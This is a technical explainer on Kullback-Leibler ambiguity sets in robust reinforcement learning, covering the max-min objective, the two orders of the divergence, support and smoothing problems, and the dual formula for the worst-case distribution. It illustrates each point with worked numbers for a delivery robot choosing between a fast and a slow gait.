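# KL-Ball Ambiguity Sets in Robust Reinforcement Learning

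## Training in one environment and acting in another

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible over time. The standard theory assumes that the program will later act in the environment where it learned. Robust reinforcement learning drops this assumption and seeks behaviour that still earns a good reward when the environment differs. It does this by planning against the worst environment in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set or, in many papers, the uncertainty set. A popular choice is the KL ball, which contains every environment within a fixed Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the training environment.

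### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- a set of states $s$, the situations in which the agent may find itself;
- a set of actions $a$;
- a transition kernel $P$, the rule giving the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ for every state and action;
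- a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of choosing each action in each state. Its value function is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given starting state:

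$$V_P^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The subscript $P$ is usually omitted when there is only one kernel, but it is needed here because the same policy has a different value under each kernel.

Suppose a delivery robot on a warehouse floor has two states, upright and fallen. While upright, it can walk fast for a reward of 1 per step or slowly for a reward of 0.4. It slips and falls with probability 0.1 at each fast step and never slips at a slow one. A fallen robot stays down and earns nothing more. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

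Nobody needs to add up the infinite sum to find the value of a policy, because the value obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V_P^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_P^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. If the robot always walks fast, its value $V$ when upright satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,V + 0.1 \times 0)$, which gives $V = 1/0.19 \approx 5.26$. If it always walks slowly, $V = 0.4 + 0.9\,V$, which gives $V = 4$, so walking fast is better.

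For the best policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over $\pi$:

$$V_P^*(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_P^*(s')\Big].$$

Value iteration solves this by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the guesses converge quickly. But every pass uses $P$, and Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the model's need for precise knowledge of the transition probabilities is restrictive.

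### Where the mismatch comes from

The planner has the nominal kernel, $P_0$, which is either the kernel of the training environment or an estimate from data. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why the deployment environment may not follow $P_0$: too little data, simulator errors, change over time, and adversarial perturbations.

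The oldest worry is having too little data to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that people typically estimate these probabilities from historical records, then ignore the statistical error and plan as if the estimate were true. Suppose an engineer watches the robot take 20 fast steps, counts two slips, and estimates the slip probability as 0.1. If the true probability were 0.2, 20 steps would still produce two slips or fewer about one time in five, so 20 steps are hardly enough to rule out a floor that is twice as slippery.

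Simulators also introduce a different kind of error, which running more simulated steps does not reduce. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, distinguishes kinematic gaps, such as wrong joint limits or poor calibration, from dynamic ones. Engineers can often reduce kinematic gaps by careful modelling. Dynamic gaps, which come from actuator latency, backlash, friction and contact, are harder to reduce, and many simulators widen them by simplifying contact or using coarse time steps to save computation. The simulated motion can then look plausible but differ from how a real robot would move.

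Not every gap between simulator and reality is a gap between kernels, though. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which reports on transferring a grasping policy from simulation to real hardware, lists perception among the main gaps. The simulator supplies an object's exact pose, while the real robot must estimate it from noisy sensors. If the state is the true pose, the object still moves as the kernel predicts but the robot's estimate of its pose is wrong, and a set of alternative kernels does not describe that error. The paper also lists objects with materials, masses or frictions that were absent from training, even though training had varied the key physical properties. These differences do change the kernel.

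The environment can drift after training. A slip probability that was accurate in spring can be wrong by autumn because the floor has worn smooth or the cleaners have switched to a different polish. There can also be disturbances, as when someone knocks into the robot, perhaps on purpose.

A wrong kernel can change which policy is best. In the robot's case, raising the slip probability from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the value of walking fast from 5.26 to $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.8) \approx 3.57$, which is below the 4 that slow walking earns. Slow walking becomes better once the slip probability passes one in six. Small errors also compound over time. The probability that the fast robot is still upright after ten steps is 0.35 at the nominal slip rate and 0.11 at twice that rate. Kim and Sreenath (2026) make this compounding central to their case for robust methods in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization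 Under Dynamics Uncertainty*.

Another reason to distrust a policy that is optimal for $P_0$ is that maximisation favours actions that look good under $P_0$, and some of them look good only because of errors in $P_0$. This hardly matters with two gaits, but with thousands of states and actions, the optimal policy can depend on many such errors.

### The max-min objective

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the single kernel $P_0$ with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ and solves

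$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; V_P^\pi(s).$$

The inner minimum is a given policy's lowest return under any kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, called the policy's robust value. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest robust value. Papers often write sup and inf instead of max and min, in case no policy or kernel attains the extreme value.

Researchers often describe the inner minimum as an adversary's move. In Iyengar's version, the decision maker commits to a policy, and the adversary sees it and picks the worst kernel in the set. The adversary is a device for computing a lower bound, the policy's robust value. The policy will earn at least this much in expectation if the deployment kernel lies in $\mathcal{P}$, but there is no such guarantee otherwise.

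Suppose the ambiguity set lets the slip probability of the fast gait be anything from 0.05 to 0.2 and keeps the slow gait fixed. The worst case for walking fast is 0.2, where the value is 3.57. Walking slowly is worth 4 whatever the adversary does, so the max-min policy is to walk slowly. If the floor is the same as it was in training, the robot gets a value of 4 instead of the 5.26 it could have had by walking fast, about 24 per cent less.

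If the cap is 0.15 instead of 0.2, the worst case for walking fast is about 4.26, and the robot should walk fast after all. The size of the set can therefore change which choice is best, but the max-min formula doesn't specify how large to make it. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) explain that a weak adversary misses changes the agent will meet, while an overly strong one makes the agent prepare for unrealistic environments.

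A reasonable alternative to max-min is to put probabilities on the candidate kernels and maximise the average value. If slip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely, and the rate stays fixed once the robot starts, always walking fast is worth $(5.26 + 3.57)/2 \approx 4.42$ on average. This is more than 4, so averaging keeps the fast gait, while max-min over the same two kernels would abandon it. Nilim and El Ghaoui, who wrote one of the founding papers of the field, objected that a Bayesian treatment needs perfect knowledge of the whole prior distribution over kernels, which practitioners rarely have. The max-min rule requires only the set of possible kernels, but it gives an unlikely kernel the same standing as a likely one.

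### KL divergence

To say which kernels are close to $P_0$, one needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The KL divergence, also known as relative entropy, of a next-state distribution $P$ from a nominal one $P_0$ is

$$D(P\|P_0) = \sum_{s'} P(s') \log \frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')}.$$

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats. A term with $P(s') = 0$ counts as zero. Whole kernels are compared separately at each state-action pair.

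The formula has a statistical reading. If the next states really come from $P$, then $D(P\|P_0)$ is the average amount per observation by which the log-likelihood favours $P$ over $P_0$. Let $P_0$ be the training floor, with probabilities 0.9 for upright and 0.1 for fallen, and let $P$ be the slippery floor with 0.8 and 0.2. Then

$$D(P\|P_0) = 0.8 \log\tfrac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \log\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.094 + 0.139 = 0.044 \text{ nats}.$$

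Floors that are close in KL divergence take many observations to tell apart. Over ten fast steps, each starting from upright, the expected evidence for the slippery floor is very weak, at 0.44 nats, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Over a hundred such steps, it is 4.4 nats, or a ratio of about 85.

The next table keeps the training floor as $P_0$ and varies the slip probability under $P$. The last column exchanges the two arguments.

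| Slip probability under $P$ | $D(P\|P_0)$ | $D(P_0\|P)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 2.303 | infinite |

No entry is negative, even though single terms of the sum can be, as the $-0.094$ above was. The reason is the inequality $\log x \le x - 1$. Apply it to $x = P_0(s')/P(s')$ wherever $P(s') > 0$, multiply by $P(s')$ and sum, and the result is

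$$-D(P\|P_0) \le \sum_{s':\,P(s')>0} \big(P_0(s') - P(s')\big) \le 0.$$

Equality holds only when the two distributions are the same.

The two columns differ, so the divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. The difference is small for moderate changes but becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the other allows. For example, the divergence between a floor on which the robot never slips and the training floor is only 0.105 nats in the first column but infinite in the second.

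$D(P\|P_0)$ is infinite whenever $P$ gives positive probability to a next state that $P_0$ rules out, because the sum then contains the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero. Suppose the real warehouse has an open drain in which the robot can get stuck, and the simulator has no drain. "Stuck" then has probability 0 under $P_0$, so any positive probability of getting stuck in the real warehouse, even one in a million, makes the divergence infinite. The slow gait never slips in training, so any chance of a slow slip on the real floor also makes the divergence infinite. If $P$ instead gives zero probability to a next state that $P_0$ allows, that does not by itself make the divergence infinite.

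### Origins

Researchers studied planning against a set of kernels before they connected it with KL divergence. Satia and Lave did so in 1973, confining the transition matrices to a polytope, a region bounded by linear constraints. Iyengar criticized this early work because it gave no method for constructing the polytope and because solving the robust problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving the ordinary one.

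Two lines of work around 2003 removed much of the difficulty. One developed alongside research on air traffic, in which Nilim and co-authors sought aircraft routes around storms that would still work well when the estimated storm probabilities were wrong. In 2003, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave a general method in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They worked with costs, so their objective is a min-max, but the problem is the same. They argued against giving each transition probability its own interval because they thought this represented statistical error poorly and led to very conservative policies. They bounded the error with KL divergence instead, and showed that the robust recursion then takes little more computation than the ordinary Bellman recursion.

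Iyengar independently reached much the same results in a 2002 technical report, which became a journal article in 2005. He credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient algorithms for these sets. He claimed as his own contribution the justification of the robust Bellman equation, which rests on a product structure in the ambiguity set that he thought earlier authors had overlooked. The term "ambiguity" also comes from his work. He followed decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" when the probabilities themselves are unknown.

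The journal version, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), includes a path-planning example in which the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical one. A strategy designed for the worst case should do better on that measure, but the more useful finding is that it did so even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates the start of the field's active period to these years.

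The founders mainly wanted to account for estimation error. In their setting, the data come from one true kernel, and the ambiguity set is a confidence region that shrinks as data accumulate. Recent papers more often start from the gap between training and deployment. Kim and Sreenath, for example, define the nominal model as the kernel of the training environment, and the policy then has to work in a different one. The formulas barely change, but the set now represents possible differences between environments rather than estimation error. A million more steps in a simulator will determine the simulator's slip probability to three decimal places, but they won't show how slippery the floor is in the warehouse where the policy will run.

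## How the KL ball is defined

### The ball at one state-action pair

The definition starts with a single state and action. For these, the nominal kernel gives a distribution $P_0(\cdot|s,a)$ over next states. The KL ball of radius $\delta$ contains every next-state distribution whose divergence from it is at most $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{B}_\delta(s,a) = \{P : D(P\,\|\,P_0(\cdot|s,a)) \le \delta\}.$$

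The ambiguity set for the whole environment contains every combination of one distribution from each ball. Wang and colleagues use the same $\delta$ for every state-action pair. Nilim and El Ghaoui let it vary, which makes sense when the data give better estimates of some transitions than others.

KL divergence is a phi-divergence, one of a family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) calls it the most prevalent phi-divergence in robust MDPs. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) instead describes the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, as the most prevalent, because linear programming can handle it.

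The robot's fast gait slips with probability 0.1 on the training floor. To isolate one step, suppose the upright state has a value of 10, which is the discounted return from earning 1 per step forever without falling, and the fallen state has a value of 0. The expected next-state value is then 9.

With two next states, a distribution is just a slip probability $q$, and the ball is the set of $q$ that satisfy

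$$q \log\frac{q}{0.1} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.9} \le \delta.$$

At $\delta = 0.1$, the solutions range from about 0.0009 to 0.257. The adversary picks the upper end, which lowers the expected next-state value from 9 to 7.43. With three or more next states, many distributions have the same divergence, and finding the worst one takes a short calculation.

A radius of 0.1 has been used before. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Mai and Jaillet, 2021) varied the radius from 0 to 0.1 in experiments on a simulated grid world and a highway-driving task. The effect of a given radius depends on how likely the event is. Here, a radius of 0.1 lets the slip probability rise by a factor of about 2.6, and the factor would be larger for a rarer event.

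The ball is convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. To see why, note that each term $P(s')\log\big(P(s')/P_0(s')\big)$ is a convex function of $P(s')$, since its second derivative is $1/P(s')$, which is positive. The sum of the terms is therefore convex too, so for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ in the ball and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$D(\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q\,\|\,P_0) \le \lambda D(P\|P_0) + (1-\lambda)D(Q\|P_0) \le \delta.$$

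For example, slip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.25 have divergences of 0.017 and 0.092, which average 0.055. An equal mixture of the two floors has a slip probability of 0.15 and a divergence of 0.012. Convexity helps with computation because the adversary minimises an expected value, which is linear in $P$, and any local minimum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global minimum.

At radius zero, the ball contains only $P_0$, because the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Robust planning then reduces to ordinary planning. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so a policy's robust value can only fall or stay the same as the radius grows.

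Some papers add a further restriction. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) admits only kernels within the radius that also belong to a feasible set, such as the kernels that a given parametric model can represent. If the model could adjust only friction, the set would contain only kernels for floors that some level of friction could produce. This restriction removes kernels that are close in divergence but make no physical sense, but it also removes the kernel of any real floor that the model cannot represent.

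### The order of the arguments

Because KL divergence is not symmetric, there are two balls with the same radius and center $P_0$. Nilim and El Ghaoui described both in 2003. Their "relative entropy" model bounds $D(P\|P_0)$ and is the KL ball defined above. Their "likelihood" model bounds $D(P_0\|P)$ and comes directly from an experiment.

Suppose someone takes action $a$ in state $s$ many times and records the fraction $f(s')$ of trials that lead to each next state. A candidate distribution $P$ then has an average log-likelihood per trial of $\sum_{s'} f(s') \log P(s')$. This is highest when $P = f$, so $f$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. A likelihood region keeps every $P$ that explains the data almost as well, in the sense that

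$$\sum_{s'} f(s')\log P(s') \ge \beta$$

for some level $\beta$ below the maximum. Subtracting both sides from $\sum_{s'} f(s')\log f(s')$ turns this into

$$D(f\|P) \le \sum_{s'} f(s')\log f(s') - \beta.$$

When $f$ is the nominal distribution, this is the likelihood ball. Its radius is the largest drop in average log-likelihood that the designer will tolerate. The engineer who counted two slips in 20 fast steps has $f = (0.9, 0.1)$. A likelihood ball of radius 0.1 contains every slip probability that makes those counts at least $e^{-20 \times 0.1} \approx 0.135$ times as likely as the best estimate does.

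At this radius, the likelihood ball allows slip probabilities from about 0.017 to 0.282, so the expected next-state value can fall to 7.18 instead of 7.43. The next table gives the highest slip probability in each ball at several radii.

| Radius $\delta$ | KL ball, $D(P\|P_0) \le \delta$ | Likelihood ball, $D(P_0\|P) \le \delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.148 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 0.282 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.575 |
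| 1 | 0.689 | 0.764 |
| 2.303 | 1 | 0.946 |

The two columns nearly agree at small radii because, for small changes, both divergences are close to

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \frac{\big(P(s')-P_0(s')\big)^2}{P_0(s')}.$$

They separate as the radius grows, and eventually their order reverses. At a radius of $\log 10 \approx 2.303$ or more, the KL ball includes a floor on which every fast step ends in a fall. The likelihood ball never includes that floor, because staying upright has zero probability there but happened in training.

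Nilim and El Ghaoui derived the likelihood model from data, but they obtained the relative-entropy model simply by swapping the arguments of the KL divergence. Iyengar gave the relative-entropy model a statistical basis too, using a large-sample approximation to build a confidence region from $D(P\|P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the estimated distribution. Neither ball has an advantage in computing time, since Nilim and El Ghaoui reduced the adversary's problem to a search over one variable in both cases. The main practical difference is how each ball treats next states with zero probability.

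### Next states that training rules out

No distribution in the KL ball gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability under $P_0$, because the divergence would be infinite. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) includes this condition, called absolute continuity, as a separate requirement in its definition of the ball. For example, if the simulator has no drain, no kernel in the ball has one.

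A larger radius cannot add next states outside the nominal support. Among distributions on that support, the one furthest from $P_0$ puts all its probability on the least likely next state. Its divergence is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is that state's nominal probability. For the fast gait, this is the 2.303 in the table. At that radius the ball already contains every distribution on "upright" and "fallen", so raising the radius to 5 or 50 adds nothing. Wang and colleagues show that once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel, robust learning becomes worst-path reinforcement learning. Worst-path reinforcement learning scores a policy by the worst sequence of states that could occur under $P_0$.

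The slow gait never slips in training, so its KL ball contains only $P_0$ at any radius, and the planner treats slow walking as perfectly safe. A simulator with deterministic dynamics has this problem at every state-action pair, so a KL ball around its kernel gives no protection.

The likelihood ball does admit unseen next states. Suppose $P$ gives a total probability $\varepsilon$ to states outside the nominal support, which leaves $1-\varepsilon$ for the states inside it. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

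$$D(P_0\|P) = -\sum_{s'} P_0(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')} \ge -\log\!\!\sum_{s':\,P_0(s')>0}\!\! P(s') = -\log(1-\varepsilon),$$

where the first sum runs over the nominal support. Equality holds when $P$ scales down all the nominal probabilities in proportion. The most that the ball can give to unseen states is therefore $1 - e^{-\delta}$, or about 9.5 per cent at $\delta = 0.1$. At that radius the slow gait could slip on up to 9.5 per cent of its steps.

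In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan classify divergences by this behaviour. A divergence can "pop" an outcome if its ball allows positive probability where the nominal distribution has zero, and it can "suppress" an outcome if its ball allows zero probability where the nominal distribution has positive. KL divergence with the nominal distribution second can suppress but not pop, and the likelihood order does the opposite. They also show that an adversary will pop only the worst outcome. The robot's fast gait can already end in a fall worth 0, so the adversary has no reason to use the drain unless getting stuck is worse than falling, perhaps because somebody has to pull the robot out.

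In a numerical example, Love and Bayraksan took six scenarios from an electricity-planning problem, gave five of them one observation each, and gave the most costly one none. With the likelihood order and a radius meant to give roughly 95 per cent confidence, the worst-case distribution put a probability of 0.627 on the unobserved scenario. A KL ball would have given it zero. With only five observations, neither figure is a sensible estimate of the risk. Love and Bayraksan suggest using a divergence that can give unobserved scenarios positive probability when experts have added scenarios they consider possible, and one that cannot when the scenarios come only from observation and have little theory behind them.

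Removing an outcome of nominal probability $p$ produces a kernel whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at least $\log\big(1/(1-p)\big)$. For a floor on which the fast gait never slips, the divergence is 0.105, so that floor falls just outside the ball of radius 0.1. The adversary would not choose it anyway, but it might remove an outcome that helps the robot. Suppose a fallen robot could get up with probability 0.05 per step. Removing this chance gives a divergence of only 0.051, so the ball of radius 0.1 contains a kernel under which a fallen robot stays down forever. Lu and colleagues, who study long-run average reward, restrict the radius of their KL balls so that every kernel in the set keeps the nominal support.

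### Smoothing the nominal kernel

The usual remedy for missing next states is to add noise to the nominal kernel before drawing the ball:

$$P_0^\eta = (1-\eta)P_0 + \eta\,U,$$

where $U$ is a distribution that covers the missing states and $\eta$ is a small number. Every state that $U$ covers now has positive nominal probability, and the KL ball around $P_0^\eta$ can give it more.

Nilim and El Ghaoui's relative-entropy model needs something of this kind because they assume that the reference distribution is positive for every next state. They suggest the maximum-likelihood estimate as the reference, but this estimate is zero for any next state that does not appear in the data. A third model in their 2003 paper shows one way to fill in the zeros. It uses a Dirichlet prior, a standard probability distribution over probability distributions, to add a constant to the observed frequency of each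 next state. They applied this adjustment to the likelihood model, but the adjusted frequencies could also serve as the centre of a KL ball.

The drawback of smoothing is that the answer depends on the added noise. Suppose the designer adds a small chance $\eta$ of falling to both gaits and leaves the radius at 0.1 and the rewards and discount factor unchanged. The next table shows the highest slip probability the ball then allows for slow walking, and the robust values of always walking slowly and always walking fast.

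| Added chance of falling, $\eta$ | Highest slip probability, slow gait | Robust value, slow | Robust value, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 3.61 | 3.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.023 | 3.33 | 3.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 2.99 | 3.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 2.32 | 2.91 |

With no noise, walking slowly is the robust choice by a wide margin. At a noise level of one in a thousand, walking fast is slightly better, and at one in a hundred it is clearly better. The radius is the same in every row, so the change in gait is due to the noise level alone. Even with noise of one in a million, the slow gait can slip on 1.2 per cent of its steps, because multiplying a tiny probability by a large factor adds little to the KL divergence.

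Without evidence of how often the slow gait slips on real floors, there is little reason to prefer one row to another. Reporting the radius but not the noise does not fully specify the ambiguity set. If the noise $U$ is uniform over all states, it gives positive probability to impossible jumps, such as from one end of the warehouse to the other, and the adversary can multiply that probability like any other. Noise confined to neighbouring positions avoids such jumps, but it leaves out any unseen state that the designer did not think of.

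In continuous state spaces, swapping the arguments does not solve the support problem. An empirical distribution puts all its probability on the observed points, while a continuous distribution gives each single point probability zero, so the divergence between them is infinite in both directions. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that a ball in the likelihood order, centred on an empirical distribution, can therefore never contain a continuous data-generating distribution.

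The paper enlarges the ball instead of adding noise at its centre. It first lets a candidate distribution shift by a small amount $\epsilon$, in a metric that accounts for how far apart the outcomes are, and then measures the KL divergence from the closest shifted version. An outcome a millimetre from an observed position is then no longer treated as entirely new. But the designer must choose the metric and $\epsilon$ as well as the radius.

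### Checking which ball a paper uses

Papers use the name "KL" for both orders. Love and Bayraksan list three works, by Calafiore, by Hu and Hong, and by Wang and co-authors, that call the likelihood order the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Mai and Jaillet call both the likelihood and relative-entropy constraints KL bounds, and use the relative-entropy one in their experiments. Different papers also write the unknown distribution as $P$, $p$ or $q$. It is safest to check which distribution multiplies the logarithm. The set is a KL ball as defined here if it is the unknown distribution, and a likelihood ball if it is the nominal one.

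A theorem about one ball does not automatically hold for the other. This applies to the formula for the worst distribution, the number of samples that learning requires, and any argument that relies on the support staying the same. The best policy can also depend on which ball is used. At radius 0.1 and without smoothing, the KL ball gives slow walking a robust value of 4 and fast walking 3.02, so the robot should walk slowly. The likelihood ball lets the slow gait slip on 9.5 per cent of its steps and the fast gait on 28.2 per cent. This lowers the robust values to 2.15 for slow walking and 2.82 for fast walking, so the robot should walk fast.

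## The worst case inside the ball

Computing a robust value requires finding the lowest expected next-state value over all distributions in the ball. With two next states, this only means finding the largest slip probability in the ball. With a thousand next states, the minimization has a thousand unknown probabilities, and value iteration repeats it for every state-action pair on every pass. KL balls are practical because this minimization reduces to a search over a single number.

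### From many probabilities to one number

Take one state-action pair and write $P_0$ for its nominal next-state distribution and $V(s')$ for the value of each next state. The adversary's problem is

$$\min_P \sum_{s'} P(s')V(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(P\|P_0) \le \delta.$$

The standard approach is to replace the limit on divergence with a price. For a price of $\lambda \ge 0$ per nat, the Lagrangian is

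$$L(P,\lambda) = \sum_{s'} P(s')V(s') + \lambda\big(D(P\|P_0) - \delta\big).$$

For any $P$ in the ball, the second term is zero or negative, so $L(P,\lambda)$ is at most the expected value under $P$. Minimising $L$ over all distributions therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected value for every $\lambda \ge 0$.

This minimum has a closed form. For $\lambda > 0$, define

$$Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big], \qquad P_\lambda(s') = \frac{P_0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}.$$

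Dividing by $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities in $P_\lambda$ sum to one. Taking logarithms of the definition gives

$$\log\frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')} = \log\frac{P(s')}{P_\lambda(s')} - \frac{V(s')}{\lambda} - \log Z_\lambda.$$

Now average both sides over $P$, multiply by $\lambda$ and substitute the result into the Lagrangian. The terms in $V$ cancel, which leaves

$$L(P,\lambda) = \lambda D(P\|P_\lambda) - \lambda\log Z_\lambda - \lambda\delta.$$

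Only the first term depends on $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $P = P_\lambda$. So $P_\lambda$ is the adversary's best choice for a given $\lambda$, and the lower bound is $-\lambda\log Z_\lambda - \lambda\delta$.

The remaining step is to choose the price that gives the highest lower bound. Suppose that at some price the divergence of $P_\lambda$ from $P_0$ is exactly $\delta$. Then $P_\lambda$ is in the ball, the price term in the Lagrangian is zero, and the expected value under $P_\lambda$ equals the lower bound. No distribution in the ball can do worse, so

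$$\min_{P:\,D(P\|P_0)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_P[V] = \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\delta\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is called the dual. At $\lambda = 0$ it is defined as its limit, the lowest value among the next states in the nominal support. This case applies when the radius $\delta$ is so large that no positive $\lambda$ makes the divergence equal to $\delta$.

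Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the same result for continuous and unbounded distributions. They work with costs, so their adversary maximises and the signs are reversed. They also showed that the worst-case cost is infinite at every positive radius if the cost has a heavy tail under the nominal distribution, meaning that very large costs are too likely for any exponential average to be finite. This cannot happen in the MDPs described here, because rewards between 0 and 1 keep every value between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

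### The worst distribution

The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales. Low-value outcomes become more likely and high-value outcomes less likely. An outcome with zero nominal probability stays at zero.

For the fast gait at radius 0.1, with values of 10 for upright and 0 for fallen as before, the divergence equals the radius when the multiplier is $\lambda \approx 8.8$. The factor is then $e^{-10/8.8} \approx 0.32$ for "upright" and 1 for "fallen". Multiplying the nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 by these factors gives weights of about 0.289 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.743 and 0.257. This is the same worst case as before, with an expected next-state value of 7.43.

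Adding a third outcome shows how the adversary divides its budget. Suppose the robot can also stumble, which is worth 5, and the nominal probabilities are 0.8 for upright, 0.1 for stumbling and 0.1 for fallen. At radius 0.1, the Lagrange multiplier on the KL constraint is again about 8.8.

| Next state | Value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 10 | 0.8 | 0.621 | 0.78 |
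| Stumbling | 5 | 0.1 | 0.137 | 1.37 |
| Fallen | 0 | 0.1 | 0.242 | 2.42 |

Each extra 5 units of value multiplies the ratio by about 0.57. The adversary raises the probability of stumbling even though falling is worse, because each further increase in one outcome's probability adds more to the KL divergence than the last. An outcome becomes more likely if its value is below $-\lambda\log Z_\lambda$, which is about 7.8 here.

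The worst distribution depends only on differences in value, so adding a constant to every $V(s')$ doesn't change it. Doubling every value doubles $\lambda$ but also leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two next states have the same value, the adversary multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, whatever their physical causes. For example, if a robot can fall by slipping or by hitting a shelf, and the two resulting states have the same value, the adversary makes both more likely in the same proportion, whereas a freshly polished floor would mainly affect the slips.

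### Small radii

When the radius is small, $\lambda$ is large and the exponential is nearly linear. Expanding the dual in powers of $1/\lambda$, with all moments taken under $P_0$, gives

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\delta \approx \mathbb{E}[V] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{2\lambda} - \lambda\delta.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $\lambda = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)/(2\delta)}$, where it equals

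$$\mathbb{E}[V] - \sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}.$$

To a first approximation, the adversary lowers the expected value by a multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple is proportional to the square root of the radius. The square root appears because shifting a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ changes the expected value in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but increases the divergence in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Making the radius a hundred times smaller therefore makes the loss only about ten times smaller.

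The variance of the next-state value for the fast gait is $100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 9$. At radius 0.1 the formula gives $9 - \sqrt{1.8} \approx 7.66$, compared with the exact 7.43. The approximation is too optimistic by 0.23, and most of the difference comes from skewness. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derived the next term:

$$\min_{P:\,D(P\|P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_P[V] = \mathbb{E}[V] - \sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(V)} + \frac{\kappa_3(V)}{3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}\,\delta + O(\delta^{3/2}),$$

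where $\kappa_3(V)$ is the third central moment, the average of $(V-\mathbb{E}[V])^3$. The fast gait usually leaves the robot slightly above its mean value and occasionally far below it, so this moment is negative:

$$\kappa_3(V) = 0.9 \times 1^3 + 0.1 \times (-9)^3 = -72.$$

The correction is $-72/27 \times 0.1 \approx -0.27$, which brings the estimate to 7.39. This overshoots by 0.04 because it omits the higher-order terms.

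If $V$ is normally distributed under $P_0$, the expansion in $1/\lambda$ ends at the variance term, so the square-root formula is exact. In this case, Hu and Hong found that the worst distribution is also normal, with the same variance and a shifted mean.

The next table compares the exact worst case for the fast gait with the two approximations.

| Radius $\delta$ | Price $\lambda$ | Exact worst case | Square-root formula | With Lam's next term |
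|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.7 | 8.55 | 8.58 | 8.55 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.39 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.05 | 6.00 | 4.67 |
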